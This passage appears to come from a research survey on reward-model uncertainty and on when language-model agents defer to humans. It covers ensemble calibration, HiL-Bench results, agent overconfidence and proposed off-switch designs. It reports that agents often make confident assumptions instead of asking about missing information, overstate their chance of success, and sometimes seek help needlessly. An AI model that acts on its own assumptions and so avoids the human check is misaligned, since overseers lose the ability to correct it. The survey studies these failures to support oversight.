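| Correlation between members' errors | Standard deviation of the belief about U | Expected loss L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | practically 0 |
| 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.074 |

The five scores are the same in every row, so the agent cannot use them to tell which row is correct. It needs an outside measure of quality, which a human who knows U provides. Her decision is therefore most valuable when the ensemble gives no sign that the agent should ask for it.

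Ensembles are still useful. In a test on 120 maths problems, Afrin and Shihab found that using five judges instead of one to select answers raised the share that were correct by 2.8 percentage points. Penalising disagreement between judges or taking their lowest score was not detectably better than averaging their scores. They also cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, which found only a weak relation between a language reward model's estimated uncertainty and its actual errors.

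### New situations

Learned reward models tend to score unfamiliar situations too highly. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) studies models that score each step of a chain of reasoning. Their scores were too high on average even for problems like those in training, and the bias was larger for unfamiliar problems. Some of the error arises because the right score for a half-finished solution depends on which language model will finish it, so a reward model that learned from one language model's attempts may not suit another's.

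Robotics provides related evidence, but it concerns models that predict what will happen, not reward models. According to *Biased Dreams* (2026), an ensemble's disagreement can stop reflecting its real errors over long predictions, so the agent overestimates its future reward. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested an ensemble whose disagreement followed the trend of its errors but understated their size by a factor of about 33. Rescaling nearly fixed this for the released model but worked in only 17 of 36 cases for a model that had not seen the test data.

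If uncertainty estimates in reward models behave similarly, a designer could use their ranking without trusting their scale. An agent could, for example, ask about the 5% of actions with the most uncertain scores. This needs no estimate of L, but the designer has to choose the percentage in advance, and the rule can't catch errors that all the ensemble members share.

### From a reward model to an agent

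Even an excellent reward model would not by itself make the agent that learns from it defer. Standard training gives the language model one score per output and a penalty for moving away from its starting point. The best policy under this objective gives an output y a probability proportional to

π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/λ),

where π₀ is the starting policy, r(y) is the score and λ here is the strength of the penalty. If developers use an ensemble's mean as the score, its spread never enters the formula. An ensemble in perfect agreement and one in violent disagreement lead to the same policy if their means are equal. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty still leaves the policy with a single number.

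The language model may have its own uncertainty, and it can learn to ask questions because a reward model can score a question like any other output. If people prefer a question to a guess when a request is vague, training will encourage the model to ask. But the model then learns when people liked being asked, which may not match the cases where min(G, L) exceeds the cost of asking.

### Whether language-model agents ask when unsure

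Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested this directly on 300 software and database tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*. In each task, they removed three to five necessary pieces of information or made them vague, and they gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated human questions. Most gaps became visible only after the agent started working. The table counts a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded.

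| Model | Database tasks solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Software tasks solved with full information | Solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 67% | 2% | 24% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 67% | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 69% | 9% | 35% |

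An agent had to resolve every gap to solve a task, so the share of gaps it asked about is a fairer measure of its judgement than the share of tasks it solved. Even by that measure, every model did poorly on the software tasks, missing most of the gaps. The models usually made a confident assumption instead of asking. Newer models may do better, and training can help. When Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions that covered the gaps, it asked better questions and solved more tasks, including in the domain it had not trained on.

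Overconfidence probably explains some of the silence. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked agents to estimate their chance of success on 100 difficult software tasks. For tasks that ended in failure, 62% of the estimates were at least 70%. Before starting, Gemini 3 Pro estimated its chance at 99% on average, on a benchmark where leading models succeeded 23–44% of the time. If success is worth 1 and failure −1, an agent with a 40% chance of success has an incentive to defer of 0.4, but if it believes its chance is 99%, it will calculate that incentive as 0.01.

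*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) shows that an agent can accurately estimate its chance of success at each step and still misjudge its chance of completing the whole task, because errors at different steps are related. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed could be anywhere from 50% to 95%. In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence that appeared late in the task.

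Agents can also ask for help too often. The seven models in *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* consulted an expert even when doing so was guaranteed to lower their score. In a wider test of 46 models, at least 16 did so more than half the time. The prompt openly offered help, whereas in HiL-Bench the agent first had to notice that something was missing. This difference may explain why models asked too often here and too rarely in HiL-Bench.

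The same experiments suggest that the models don't weigh the benefit of asking against its cost. Raising the expert's stated accuracy from 60% to 95%, when asking had no cost, should have increased requests by 42 to 72 percentage points, but the actual changes ranged from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 6. When the models were given the probabilities and costs, they chose the better option only 58–69% of the time, compared with 83–99.7% when the expected score of each option was written out.

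### What a designer could add

These failures are a reason not to let the language model decide when to ask. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), the agent rates how unclear a request is from 0 to 1, and its instructions require it to ask if the rating reaches a threshold. A separate program can go further and calculate the expected score of each option, much as REVOIR does. In *Language models seek help*, such a program earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices.

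However, a version of the program that used only each model's average accuracy did just as well as one that used the model's confidence in each answer. The gain therefore came almost entirely from doing the arithmetic correctly, not from information about which answers were doubtful. That information is essential for an off switch, because an agent that has only an estimate of its average reliability will ask humans about everything or about nothing.

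A policy that acts on the uncertainty estimate looks like the easiest requirement for deference to meet, because a program outside the model can supply that policy and make the human's answer binding. Setting the zero of the reward scale at shutdown also seems achievable if developers collect comparisons with shutdown. Current posteriors do not provide reliable calibration in new situations or a credible lower tail. Their calibration tests mostly cover familiar choices between responses, and the probability they give to severe harm depends heavily on the distribution shape the designer picked.

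A designer could fill this gap by adding a small probability that every member of the ensemble is wrong. In the example with five scores, giving a 1% probability to U = −1 and dividing the rest equally among the five values raises L from 0 to 0.01. The agent would then ask if the penalty for asking were 0.001, and would tolerate an error rate of about 1% if there were no penalty. But the designer would have to estimate both the 1% and the size of the harm from records of how often reward models have failed together and how much damage followed.
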